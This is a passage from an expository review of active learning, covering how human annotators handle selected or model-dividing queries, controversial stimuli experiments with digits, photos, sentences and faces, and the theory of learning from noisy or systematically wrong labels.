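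They also found many errors that repeated labeling wouldn't fix. All ten workers gave a wrong label to 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If each worker had erred independently about a quarter of the time, the chance of even one such article would be less than 1%. One of the 89 articles is about currency traders becoming more pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers labeled it business and one labeled it sports, but the dataset's label is "world". Most readers would probably agree with the nine. An error rate measured against a dataset's labels therefore includes some cases where the dataset's label is doubtful, and an uncertain model may well select those cases too.

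Workers declined to answer for 3% of the news articles and plots and 8% of the complaints. These averages cover all the texts, so they don't show whether workers declined more often on the selected ones. Schumann and Rehbein's annotator was barely more likely to skip the sentences a classifier was least sure about than randomly chosen ones.

### Queries outside the allowed classes

Sometimes none of the available labels is correct. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, but its pool also contains horses and wolves. Park, Shin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Meta-Query-Net* that a picture of a horse or wolf lacks the features of either class, so the model is unsure about it and its acquisition score is high. Researchers call selection from such a pool open-set active learning. Real pools can contain many irrelevant items. Park and colleagues cite figures showing that 82% of Google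 image search results matched the query on average, but only 48% did for unpopular subjects.

Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Open-set Annotation*, measured a method's precision as the share of its queries that belong to an allowed class. Only 20–40% of the classes were allowed in their tests on standard image collections, so most random queries also fell outside them. Selecting by uncertainty or by BALD gave lower accuracy than random choice in most cases, possibly because both favored images from classes that weren't allowed. Karamcheti and colleagues describe the committee in this version of BALD as copies of one network with different parts switched off at random.

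*Revisiting Unknowns* (Zong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a larger network. Methods that selected images only for how informative they were chose too many from outside the allowed classes. After ten rounds, selecting by uncertainty gave lower accuracy than selecting at random in eight of nine settings, by up to 8 points. These tests were severe, with 60–90% of the classes outside the allowed set by design, so the loss would be smaller with a carefully assembled pool.

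A person can easily answer a query about a horse if the form has a "neither" button, but can't answer it without one. A more specific answer than "neither" can be useful. When Zong and colleagues also trained a model on the true classes of images outside the allowed classes, its accuracy on the allowed classes improved, whereas labeling all those images "unknown" sometimes reduced it.

Filtering out such images isn't always best. Park and colleagues found that a method favoring images from allowed classes did better in early rounds, but one favoring informative images overtook it later, despite wasting more queries. Once a model has learned the easy cases, a few good hard ones can justify the wasted queries.

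### What practitioners report

Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, 63 of whom had used active learning. Of those 63, 37 had run into items that were undecidable, ambiguous or subjective. This was the most common obstacle, though 35 had found it difficult to work with several annotators.

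Of the 48 who had used active learning with human annotators, 21 had to change their labeling scheme, for example by adding a class, because difficult examples came up. Twelve of those 21 relabeled earlier items. The difficult examples may have benefited some projects, since 15 of the 63 users said they used the method partly to find such examples for their guidelines.

The survey can't show that selection made hard cases more common, because nobody was asked how often they arose with random items. Many projects couldn't have detected the problem anyway. In 15 of the 48, each item had at most one label, so disagreement between annotators couldn't show up. When annotators disagreed, another 14 projects chose one of their labels, and six deleted the item.

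Few respondents said that active learning had failed outright. They rated it as effective or very effective in 22 of 33 projects since 2020, and as ineffective or very ineffective in three. Twenty-eight of those 33 respondents would use it again, and two would not, saying that it doesn't work well enough in practice. Romberg and colleagues recruited partly by writing to people who had published on active learning, which may have made the responses too favorable. Only five of the 33 projects selected items by disagreement, so the ratings mostly concern other methods.

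### How often people contradict themselves

Annotators would make some of these mistakes on any set of items. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowd workers answer 200 questions twice, two weeks apart. Each question asked whether a text was offensive, whether a text was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, or whether a phrase referred to something. The workers changed their answers 25.8% of the time, with rates ranging from about 20% for the questions on reference to 31% for those on positive and negative texts.

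For a question with two possible answers, random slips in 15% of answers are enough to cause that much contradiction, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 is about 0.26. An extra 3 to 7 points of disagreement or error on selected items looks modest next to this. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that had divided earlier annotators, and people would probably contradict themselves less on ordinary ones.

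Two different workers gave the same answer 66.7% of the time, only 7.5 points less often than one worker asked twice. If workers had disagreed because of settled personal views, they would have agreed with themselves far more than with each other. Most of the disagreement between people on these contested questions seems to have been random error, which repetition can average out. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may have been inattention.

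Researchers rarely know how consistently annotators agree with themselves. A search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications found only 56 that reported it. Without this baseline, researchers can't tell whether a wrong answer to a selected query comes from the query or from the annotator's usual rate of slips.

### Live answers and stored ones

Of the five selection experiments in this section, the four by Totakura, Ning, Park and Zong and their colleagues reused stored labels. Only Hachey and colleagues had people label what a committee selected, and their figures on agreement and time still come from re-sorted labels. Schumann and Rehbein's annotator and Barnaby's 18 students also answered live, but Schumann and Rehbein selected items by a single classifier's uncertainty, and Barnaby's study compared ways of asking rather than comparing selected inputs with random ones.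 This count excludes experiments that use human judgments to compare models and those that collect preferences to train reward models, which score a system's outputs.

Replaying a dataset's official labels hides any difficulty people might have. Suppose annotators would be right about 95% of random inputs and 70% of selected ones. The replay returns the official label every time, so random sampling and the selection method both appear to get perfect answers, and the selection method gets credit for queries that people would often have answered wrongly. All three open-set experiments replayed labels this way, so they can show that a method wastes queries but not how well people would have answered them.

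Replaying individual people's answers, as Totakura and colleagues did, is better because it keeps the mistakes those people made. It is also better than using programs instead of people. When the researchers replaced the workers with ten machine-learning models, the accuracy of most selection methods stayed level or fell, and was lower than with the human answers.

Even so, stored human answers collected in random order can't show whether people tire, or improve with practice, in a real project where most of what they see is hard. When Hachey's students labeled the random set, the difficult sentences were scattered among easy ones. In the live experiment, they got 50 selected sentences at a time, a size the researchers chose partly to avoid straining them.

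## What do people see in inputs chosen or built to divide models?

Vision researchers and cognitive scientists have collected many live answers to questions that divide models, though for a different purpose. They treat each finished model as a theory of how people see or read, and use people's answers to find which theory comes closest. Ordinary inputs don't help much with this, because good models mostly give the same answers to them. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) started with nine models that read handwritten digits. All nine fit the familiar data well, like an active learner's surviving hypotheses, with error rates from 0.24% to 3.21% on ordinary test images. The researchers then built images on which the models disagreed, called controversial stimuli.

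Ideally, they write, they would have ranked images by expected information gain, as BALD does. That was difficult for large networks without strong assumptions, so they used a simpler score. It takes two models, A and B, and two digits, such as 7 and 3. Each model rates every digit separately, so it can report several digits in an image or none. The score for an image x is the smallest of four numbers:

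c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that x contains a 7. Suppose A gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 80% to a 3 and 10% to a 7. The four numbers are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. If both models give 50% to each digit, the score is only 0.50, and the researchers wanted at least 0.75. The score therefore favors confident disagreement.

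The search began with random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, 720 in all, and mixed in 100 real test digits. Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could rate several digits highly, or rate all ten at zero to report that they saw no digit.

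### Who sits on the committee

Six of the nine models had learned only to map images to labels. When the search looked for images that would divide two ordinary classifiers of this kind, it found images that both classified as digits with high confidence but that looked meaningless to people. Baum and Lang's program had produced hybrids of real characters, but many of these images didn't resemble characters at all. Traces of recognizable digits appeared when one of the two classifiers had been through a type of adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its input.

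The other three models also represent what digits look like. One, called ABS (for "analysis by synthesis"), has a separate image generator for each digit and classifies a picture by how well each generator can account for it. Another, a Gaussian kernel density estimator, measures how close the picture is to the training examples of each digit. The third redraws the picture as each digit in turn and compares the errors. When an image was built to make one of these three disagree with any of the six classifiers, it was almost always recognizable as the digit that the model with the richer representation had reported.

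This is probably because the search has to draw something close to a 7 to make ABS confident that the image is a 7. A plain classifier needs only enough of the cues that distinguish 7s from the other digits in its training data, and a pattern that looks like noise can contain them. One model like ABS is enough to make the picture recognizable, because the score is high only when both models are confident. So whether people can answer a built query depends on which models are on the committee.

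Golan and colleagues tested several other ways to get recognizable images. They trained a network on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs, all marked as containing no digit, but it still classified meaningless images as digits. Ten separate networks, one for each digit, didn't help either, nor did visual features learned from ordinary photographs. Starting the search from a real digit instead of noise can leave a visible digit in the result, but that digit may come from the starting picture and have nothing to do with either model, so the researchers recommend starting from noise. A person who saw an 8 left over from the starting picture could answer easily, but the answer would match neither of the models' classifications, 3 and 7.

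Recognizable images have a drawback for an active learner, because asking people about them yields little information if they nearly always see the digit that ABS reports. If people agreed with ABS 95% of the time (an invented figure), each answer would provide only about 0.29 bits of information, compared with the full bit that query by committee assigns to an even split.

The evidence on recognizability is also partly informal. Golan and colleagues describe what they themselves could see in the images, and they summarize the 30 people's ratings as correlations with each model's ratings. These correlations don't show how many images people rated zero for every digit.

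### Objects were harder than digits

A second experiment used seven models that sort small color photographs into ten categories, such as cats, horses and trucks. In each of two runs, 30 people rated 420 built images and 60 natural ones. The second run used a new set of built images. Pairs of ordinary classifiers again produced images with no visible object.

This time, however, people mostly couldn't make out the categories that the Gaussian kernel density estimator assigned to the images. It misclassified 61% of ordinary test photographs, so it evidently represented things like cats and trucks too crudely to help.

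ABS reportedly doesn't work on such photographs, so Golan and colleagues used a hybrid called JEM-20, which was trained both to classify images and to estimate how realistic they were. When JEM-20 was paired with the density estimator, the search produced almost natural-looking images in which people could see the category JEM-20 had assigned. The results were less consistent when it was paired with an adversarially trained classifier. JEM-20's category was often visible, but some images showed the other model's category, both categories or neither. When two models each capture part of what people see, an image can be ambiguous to people.

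The ratings from this experiment can't show how often people saw nothing. In pilot runs, a minority of participants rated every category zero for every image that wasn't natural. The researchers then told participants that each image would contain hints of at least one category, and asked them to give at least 25% to any category an image reminded them of. They also offered a $5 bonus for doing well on objects that were hard to recognize. These instructions made sense for comparing models, since even a faint resemblance is useful evidence about human vision. But they discouraged people who couldn't tell what an image showed from saying so, and an active learner would need that answer.

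### Photographs selected from the web

Researchers can avoid meaningless images by selecting real photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *I Am Going MAD*, using what they call the maximum discrepancy competition. They ran 11 image classifiers on 168,000 photographs from Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they took the 30 photographs on which the two differed most, for a total of 1,650.

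The 11 classifiers choose among 1,000 categories, and Wang and colleagues measured how far apart two labels are using WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The distance is the length of the shortest path between the labels, with links near the top counting for more. A fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart, while two kinds of water bird are only 0.0037 apart. Confusing a chihuahua with a watermelon therefore counts for much more than confusing two breeds of dog. Both classifiers in a disagreement also had to be at least 80% confident, since a photograph near a classifier's boundary reveals less about how to correct it.

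Five graduate students with expertise in computer vision labeled the photographs. Picking the right category out of 1,000 is hard for a person, so the students instead said whether each photograph contained what the first classifier predicted and whether it contained what the second predicted. A majority vote settled disagreements. Exactly one classifier was right for 53.5% of the photographs, both were right for 32.9%, and neither was right for 13.6%.

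Both classifiers can be right because a photograph may show several things, such as guacamole in a mortar. If the students had had to choose between the two predictions, their answers would have been arbitrary or wrong for 46.5% of the photographs. The two questions avoid this, but when both answers are no, the researchers learn only that the photograph shows neither of the predicted things.

These percentages leave out the hardest photographs. If more than three of the five students had difficulty with a photograph, the researchers discarded it and used the one with the next-largest disagreement. They don't report how many they replaced. If they replaced 300, for example, only about 45% of all the photographs the students looked at produced a clear winner. The students didn't label a random sample for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much harder the selected photographs were.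 But Wang and colleagues describe them as visually much harder than standard test images, with partly hidden objects, uneven lighting, rare colors and unusual angles.

Photographs selected to divide two classifiers were less useful when the classifiers were evenly matched. When two classifiers had similar accuracy on the photographs selected for them, that accuracy tended to be low, and both were wrong more often than both were right. This could be a problem for an active learner, because its committee members all fit the same labels and may be evenly matched too.

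### Selected and built sentences in one experiment

The best direct comparison of selected and built inputs is *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022). It used nine language models, from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2, an early model of the kind behind today's chatbots. Each model assigns a probability to any sentence. The researchers showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing. Ten people judged each pair.

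Some pairs consisted of real sentences selected because two models strongly disagreed about which was more likely. In one pair, GPT-2 favored "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" over "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model and all ten people favored the sentence about rust.

A program built sentences by starting with a real one and replacing its words one at a time. It looked for replacements that made the sentence less likely under one model but kept it at least as likely as the original under the other. It then started again with the models' roles reversed. One search turned "I need to see how this played out" into "You have to realize is that noise again".

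The share of pairs on which at least nine of the ten people agreed varied widely:

| Pair | Number of pairs | At least nine of ten agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two random real sentences | 90 | 52.2% |
| Two real sentences selected for disagreement | 360 | 36.6% |
| A real sentence and one built from it | 720 | 67.6% |
| Two built sentences | 360 | 60.0% |

Ten people can make their choices in 1,024 ways, and 22 of those reach this level of agreement, so people choosing at random would reach it about 2% of the time. Selecting real sentences for model disagreement reduced strong agreement among people by almost 16 percentage points. The figure for random pairs comes from 90 pairs and could easily be off by 5 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

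Built sentences, by contrast, produced more agreement than random ones. Both sentences in a selected pair came from real text, so people could reasonably find either one likely. When one sentence is real and the other has broken grammar, people only have to spot the broken one. Similarly, Schumann and Rehbein's annotator skipped fewer generated sentences than real ones.

However, the pairs people agreed on most weren't the best for choosing between models. People consistently preferred real sentences to built ones, but each model was used in some pairs as the one that rated the built sentence at least as likely, so all nine models did worse than chance on these pairs. Pairs of two built sentences were more useful, because they separated the models most clearly and people still agreed strongly on 60% of them. Overall agreement on these pairs was also higher than for random real sentences.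 Golan and colleagues still had reason to worry about them, since two sentences can be wrong in different ways and people may weigh the faults differently, which may have happened with some pairs.

The form of the question probably helped. The researchers made people choose between two sentences because ratings of single sentences shift with what people have just read. A comparison can also have an answer when both sentences are bad, whereas "Is this a 3 or a 7?" has none if the picture contains no digit. The researchers also replaced 21 participants who picked a real sentence over a scrambled version of it fewer than 11 times out of 12, so the agreement figures come from attentive readers.

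Agreement is a sensible measure here because the researchers wanted models that predict people's judgments. As with Hachey's students, though, it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Keeping built faces natural

A search can also produce sensible inputs if researchers restrict it directly. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six neural networks with the same design that had learned different tasks, such as identifying people or recognizing objects. In the experiment, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The pairs came in 72 sets, half of them random and half found by searching for disagreement among the networks.

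Some of the faces came from a three-dimensional face model with adjustable settings for shape and skin texture. Without limits, the search quickly pushed the most important settings to extremes and produced "implausible and caricatured faces". Guo and colleagues therefore kept every setting within two standard deviations of the average face. For a second, photorealistic face generator, they penalized images that a face detector rated unlikely to be faces. They generated 36 candidate sets for each type of face, excluded those with visible flaws or unnatural faces, and kept the 12 that best separated the networks in simulations.

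People's judgments of these faces still had a lot in common, including something that the networks missed. The average ranking by the other participants predicted a person's ranking better than any of the networks did. With front-facing faces from the three-dimensional model, its lead over the best network was 0.14 for random pairs and 0.25 for built ones, measured as a difference between transformed correlations. When the heads were turned, the lead was 0.50 for random pairs and 0.47 for built ones.

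Participant screening weakens this evidence. Guo and colleagues excluded 253 of 1,117 people for failing a practice task, finishing in under eight minutes or ranking repeated pairs inconsistently. If the built faces made some people inconsistent, this screening would have removed them before the analysis.

It wasn't always necessary to build faces that would make the networks disagree. Random front-facing faces from the three-dimensional model showed no significant differences between the networks, but random photorealistic faces did. On the photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people from photographs beat all five others. As with Tamkin's pictures of birds, a varied enough collection of ordinary inputs can include good questions.

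The results for faces and sentences suggest that the limits on the search matter more than whether an input is selected or built. A face generator can't easily turn a face into static, and a program that swaps whole words in a real sentence will at least produce words. The search for digits had no such limit of its own, so its images were recognizable only when one of the models provided one.

### When people see neither

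In August 2026, Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte published a review of this field, "Making models disagree to learn how brains compute", in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), the review covers both designed and selected inputs and connects them to Bayesian optimal experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments by how informative their results are expected to be.

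In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about the review, Kriegeskorte discusses what happens when one model classifies an image as a 3, another classifies it as a 7, and people see nothing in it. He says the image has exposed a weakness in both models, so researchers need a new model. This is common, since the researchers usually find that all their current models are wrong.

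In the study of human vision, the models are supposed to predict what people see, so "no digit" is the right answer and a model that confidently reports a 7 is wrong. People can find and report that answer if the form lets them. The query meets the first three conditions for a useful question and fails only the fourth, because the answer doesn't separate the two models.

An active learner usually needs that separation, and the answer "neither" can mislead it. In the earlier example, A gave 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gave 80% to a 3 and 10% to a 7. If the two ratings are independent, A gives the image a 9.5% probability of containing neither digit (0.10 × 0.95), and B gives it 18% (0.20 × 0.90). A learner that updated by Bayes' rule would then favor B by almost two to one, only because B was less confident about a meaningless image. That is little reason to expect B to read real digits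 better. Wang and colleagues likewise note that a photograph both classifiers get wrong contributes less to the comparison between them when the labelers don't supply the correct category.

Results on built images can also give a poor idea of how well models handle ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues report the average correlation between each digit model's ratings and people's, separately for built images and real digits:

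| Model | Error rate on real digits | Correlation on built images | Correlation on real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier (small VGG) | 0.47% | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| ABS | 1.00% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian kernel density estimator | 3.21% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

On images built to divide the models, the density estimator matched people better than the ordinary classifier, even though it made almost seven times as many errors on real digits. A researcher who wants a model of human vision, or a program that won't find digits in noise, has good reason to care about the built images. The classifier would be the better choice for reading postcodes on ordinary envelopes.

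## What does an unreliable answer do to the learner?

The students in Barnaby and colleagues' study answered one kind of query correctly 64.1% of the time and another kind 88.5% of the time. For a learner that uses answers to choose between hypotheses, this gap is much larger than it looks.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and one predicts "cow" for a photograph while the other predicts "camel". The learner lacks one bit of information. If the person answers wrongly with probability e, the hypothesis that matches the answer ends up with a probability of 1 − e, and the other with e. The remaining uncertainty is H(e), so the answer has supplied

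1 − H(e) bits.

A person who is always right supplies one bit of information per answer. This falls to 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%, 0.12 at 30%, and zero at 50%. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) uses the same model of error, which flips the true label with a fixed probability. For a two-way question, the students' two levels of accuracy would supply 0.06 and 0.49 bits per answer, so one answer at the higher level would give about as much information as eight at the lower.

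Errors also change which queries are worth asking. A photograph that splits the hypotheses evenly supplies 0.12 bits if people get it wrong 30% of the time. A photograph on which 90% of the hypotheses agree supplies 0.47 bits if people always get it right, though ranking by H(p) would put it well below the first.

### Asking more than once

If the errors are random, the learner can repeat a query and take a majority vote. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result about averages, says that the majority of R independent answers is wrong with probability at most

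exp(−2R(1/2 − e)²).

| Error rate | Bits from one answer | Answers that guarantee a 95% reliable vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 38 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 150 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The bound overestimates how many answers are needed. An exact calculation gives 3 answers at a 10% error rate and about 65 at 40%. With either method, halving the distance between the error rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of answers.

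A search by repeated halving succeeds only if every vote is right. By Hoeffding's bound, 17 answers to each query at 90% accuracy are enough to be 95% sure that ten votes are all right, which makes 170 answers in total. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyzes this voting strategy and then a better one that never eliminates a hypothesis. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that agrees with the answer by 1 − β and the weight of every other hypothesis by β, where β is an assumed error rate below one half. It then picks a query that splits the total weight about evenly.

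Finding the right threshold among 1,024 by halving takes ten answers if all of them are correct. If the true error rate is 10% and β is set to 25%, Nowak's guarantee gives a 95% chance of finding it after about 100 answers. The guarantee requires each answer to be more likely right than wrong, and β to be higher than the true error rate so that the learner doesn't react too strongly to any one answer.

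DivDis tolerates random errors too, because it keeps the head that matches the most labels. If its two heads disagree on all 16 queries and each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, the correct head matches more of the answers than the other head about 93% of the time. With a single query, its chance would be 70%.

### Eliminating after one answer

Much of the theory of active learning uses a stricter rule, under which one contrary label permanently removes a hypothesis. If every query has an error rate of e, the true hypothesis remains after ten queries with probability (1 − e)¹⁰. That is 0.82 at a 2% error rate and 0.35 at 10%.

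Later correct answers can't undo the effect of a wrong one. In the number-guessing game, suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the person wrongly labels 0.5 as positive. The learner discards every threshold above 0.5. It then asks about 0.25, 0.375 and so on, and the person correctly labels each of them negative. After nine correct answers, the learner has narrowed the threshold to within a thousandth of 0.5, and no contradiction between the answers has revealed the mistake.

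Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active learning strategies "noise seeking", because the most informative inputs are often the ones people are most likely to mislabel. They point out that strict elimination of contradicted hypotheses is safe only if some hypothesis fits every label. In that case, a contradicted hypothesis is wrong however the learner chose its queries. If no hypothesis is perfect, one that does badly on the selected inputs may still be the best on ordinary ones.

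### Errors that reviewers share

Voting and reweighting rely on independent errors. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) distinguishes these errors, as in a noisy measurement, from persistent ones, where repeating a query always gets the same answer. After a persistent error, a different query can still help if its error is unrelated to the first. But when reviewers share a habit, a different query of the same kind doesn't help.

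In the earlier example, reviewers treat a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. The learner has two equally likely hypotheses, one based on the lung and one on the drain, and it assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time. It asks about ten X-rays of patients whose lungs have recovered but whose drains are still in place. The reviewers get eight of them wrong.

Under the learner's assumption, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favor of the hypothesis it matches. Eight answers match the drain and two match the lung, so the final odds are 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, in favor of the drain, which is the wrong hypothesis. Another ten answers with the same pattern would raise the odds to about 280 billion to 1.

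The learner has little reason to suspect a problem. If the drain hypothesis were true and reviewers were 90% accurate, at least two of ten answers would contradict it about a quarter of the time. Assuming a lower accuracy weakens the conclusion but doesn't reverse it. At 60%, the odds would still favor the drain by about 11 to 1.

The ten answers contain information about the lung. If the learner were told that reviewers were right only 20% of the time on these X-rays, it would count each answer as evidence for the hypothesis it contradicts, and would reach odds of about 4,000 to 1 for the right one. But it can't infer the reviewers' accuracy from the answers alone, because the answers are equally consistent with the drain hypothesis being true and with the reviewers looking at drains.

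A routine check of the reviewers might not reveal the problem either. Suppose X-rays with leftover drains make up 3% of the pool, and reviewers label 20% of them and 92% of the rest correctly. On a random sample, the reviewers would score about 90%, which matches the learner's assumed accuracy. That assumption fails only on the X-rays with drains, which are the ones the learner selects for review.

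### Wrong answers near the boundary

Some theories allow label errors to depend on the input. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) notes that incorrect labels often cluster near the boundary between two classes, for example on pictures that could show either a wolf or a dog. If a method selects inputs near the boundary, many of the labels it collects may therefore be wrong. However, the paper's main results use error-free labels, and even then such a method can do worse than choosing inputs at random.

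In the number-guessing game, errors near the threshold do limited harm. If people misjudge only numbers within 0.05 of the threshold, strict halving still ends up within about 0.05 of it, however they answer in that range. The error at 0.5 did far more harm because the true threshold was 0.4 away.

Angluin and colleagues' suggestion that nobody needs to care how a classifier labels a blur can be made a formal assumption, as in the model of unreliable boundary queries that Avrim Blum and colleagues proposed in 1995. In this model, queries near the boundary can get wrong answers or "don't care", all other queries get correct answers, and ordinary inputs never fall near the boundary. Under these conditions, they showed how to learn the overlap of two regions that each have a flat boundary.

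That guarantee is harder to get in two dimensions than in one. A learner could locate a straight boundary from two points on it. But if the points are 0.2 apart and each is off by 0.05, in opposite directions, the line tilts so much that it is about one unit off at a distance of two units. Small errors on blurs can then make the learner mislabel clear digits, so it has to choose its crossing points carefully.

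Under the model, every error can fall in the disagreement region, but only if that region lies close to the true boundary. A cow on sand is far from the boundary between cows and camels, and the X-ray with a leftover drain may show a perfectly healthy lung. The hypotheses disagree about these inputs because they use different cues. If a person mislabels one of these inputs, the learner may adopt the wrong cue and misclassify many ordinary inputs. The assumption that ordinary inputs never fall in the unreliable region also fails here, since hospitals do take X-rays that show leftover drains.

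Theories of constructed queries often leave out errors. Wang and Dughmi assume correct labels in their 2026 analysis and leave noise for future work.

### How close the error rate comes to one half

Another approach, called bounded noise or Massart noise, lets the error rate vary from input to input as long as it stays below some fixed limit under 50%. Balcan and Hanneke (2011), in *Robust Interactive Learning*, report that bounded noise changes the number of queries active learning needs by only constant and logarithmic factors. This holds even when errors concentrate in the disagreement region, provided that people stay clearly better than chance there.

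The constant factors can be large, as the 150 answers for a single vote at 60% accuracy show. The exponential saving can also disappear if accuracy falls toward 50% at the threshold. Suppose a person's error rate at a distance Δ from the threshold is 1/2 − Δ. By Hoeffding's bound, a 95% reliable vote takes 150 answers at a distance of 0.1, about 600 at 0.05 and about 2,400 at 0.025. Each time the interval halves, the next vote needs four times as many answers, so the total grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) uses a more general version of this error pattern and also allows labelers to abstain.

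*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) simulates errors that become more likely as inputs get harder, again keeping the probability of error below one half. It measures difficulty from a reference boundary that needn't match the learner's own. This is sensible because inputs that are hard for the learner may be easy for people, like the words on a black car in Karamcheti and colleagues' study.

Bounded noise assumes an error rate below 50% on every input, so it doesn't cover the reviewers who get eight X-rays in ten wrong. Even a small group of inputs with a higher error rate violates the assumption, and those inputs could be the only ones that separate two hypotheses.

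### Learning without a perfect hypothesis

Agnostic active learning drops the assumption that some hypothesis fits every label. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford introduced a method called A² (for "agnostic active") that works in rounds. The learner draws random inputs from the disagreement region, gets their labels, and uses them to calculate a range for each hypothesis's error rate. It discards a hypothesis only if the bottom of its range is above the top of another's. When the region has shrunk to half its previous size, a new round begins with fresh labels from the smaller region.

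Balcan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, A² returns a hypothesis with an error rate of at most η + ε, where η is the error rate of the best available hypothesis and ε is the extra error that the user will accept. Error is measured against the labels people give. The proof assumes only that input-label pairs are drawn independently from a fixed source, so it holds however the wrong labels arose. A² never needs many more labels than learning from random inputs would.

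The guarantee holds even if every error lies in the disagreement region, but the learner saves fewer labels. Suppose the best hypothesis contradicts 1% of all labels, all of them inside the region. When the region contains 20% of inputs, the best hypothesis contradicts 5% of the queried labels. That rises to 25% when the region shrinks to 4% of inputs, and to 50%, no better than guessing, when it shrinks to 2%.

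For thresholds, Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows roughly like log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed extra error, as long as the best hypothesis's error rate, η, is below ε/16. Once η exceeds ε, the number grows like η²/ε², and an earlier result shows that no active learner can avoid this. If η is 10%, reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% takes about a hundred times as many labels.

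A rough calculation explains the formula. The number of labels needed to tell two good hypotheses apart is proportional to their error rate divided by the square of the gap between them, which is η/ε² on random inputs. Inside a region that contains a fraction Z of the inputs, the error rate rises to η/Z. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains that the gap grows by the same factor, to ε/Z, so the number of labels is proportional to Zη/ε². The region can't usefully shrink far below η, so the best result is about η²/ε². At a 10% error rate, that is about a tenth of the labels that random selection needs, which is a worthwhile reduction but far from an exponential one.

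Until recently, researchers had proved a saving like this only for some kinds of hypothesis. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved it for all of them. The main term in the number of labels is always smaller than with random inputs, by a factor proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate.

More powerful questions don't remove this limit. Balcan and Hanneke let the learner show a person a set of perhaps a hundred images and ask for an example of a house. They prove that the number of queries still grows at least as fast as dη²/ε², where d measures how rich the set of hypotheses is.

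The proof uses a hard case in which all the errors fall in the disagreement region. For η = 10% and ε = 1%, 76% of inputs are copies of one point that people always label correctly. The other 24% are spread over d − 1 points, on which people are right only about 58% of the time. The learner has to work out the better label for each of these points separately, which takes on the order of 100 answers per point.

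Nowak offers a simpler safeguard that works with any active learner. The learner uses a third of its labels on actively chosen queries to produce one candidate hypothesis, and a third on random inputs to produce another. It uses the last third on random inputs where the two candidates disagree, then keeps the candidate that makes fewer mistakes on them. With n labels, its expected error is at most √(3/n) above that of the better candidate. This margin is 10 percentage points with 300 labels and 1 point with 30,000.

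### Matching the reviewers or the truth

These agnostic guarantees measure error against the labels people give, which may differ from the truth. If reviewers share a mistake, the hypothesis that best matches their labels may repeat it.

In the X-ray example, images with leftover drains make up 3% of the pool, and reviewers mislabel 80% of them. Suppose untreated patients with collapsed lungs make up another 5%, and reviewers label 92% of those correctly. The lung and drain hypotheses give different labels for both groups. The reviewers' labels differ from the lung hypothesis on 2.8% of the pool and from the drain hypothesis on 5.2%, so an agnostic learner will choose the lung hypothesis. If untreated patients make up only 1% of the pool, the figures are 2.5% for the lung hypothesis and 1.5% for the drain hypothesis. The same learner will then choose the drain hypothesis, because it matches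 the reviewers' labels better.

The mix of queries therefore matters when errors are systematic. A² samples the disagreement region at random, so groups of inputs appear among its queries in the same proportions as in the region. In the first case, the untreated patients outweigh the leftover drains. A learner that took only the highest-scoring inputs might pick mostly leftover drains and reach the opposite conclusion from the same reviewers' answers.

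### Inputs with more than one reasonable label

In the cases so far, every question had a right answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind the usual active learning procedure: each input has one true label, the labeler always gives it, and all inputs are equally hard to label. The paper uses "human label variation" to mean reasonable differences between people's labels, caused by ambiguity or subjectivity, as distinct from mistakes.

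Mistakes and real disagreement can produce identical counts. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a comment offensive, and 60 of 100 people read a smudged digit as a 3. If the digit is a 3, the other 40 readers made a mistake, and a majority vote recovers the right label. If the comment offends some readers and not others, a majority vote discards the views of the 40 who weren't offended. More answers will make the vote more certain, but the label will still misrepresent how people see the comment.

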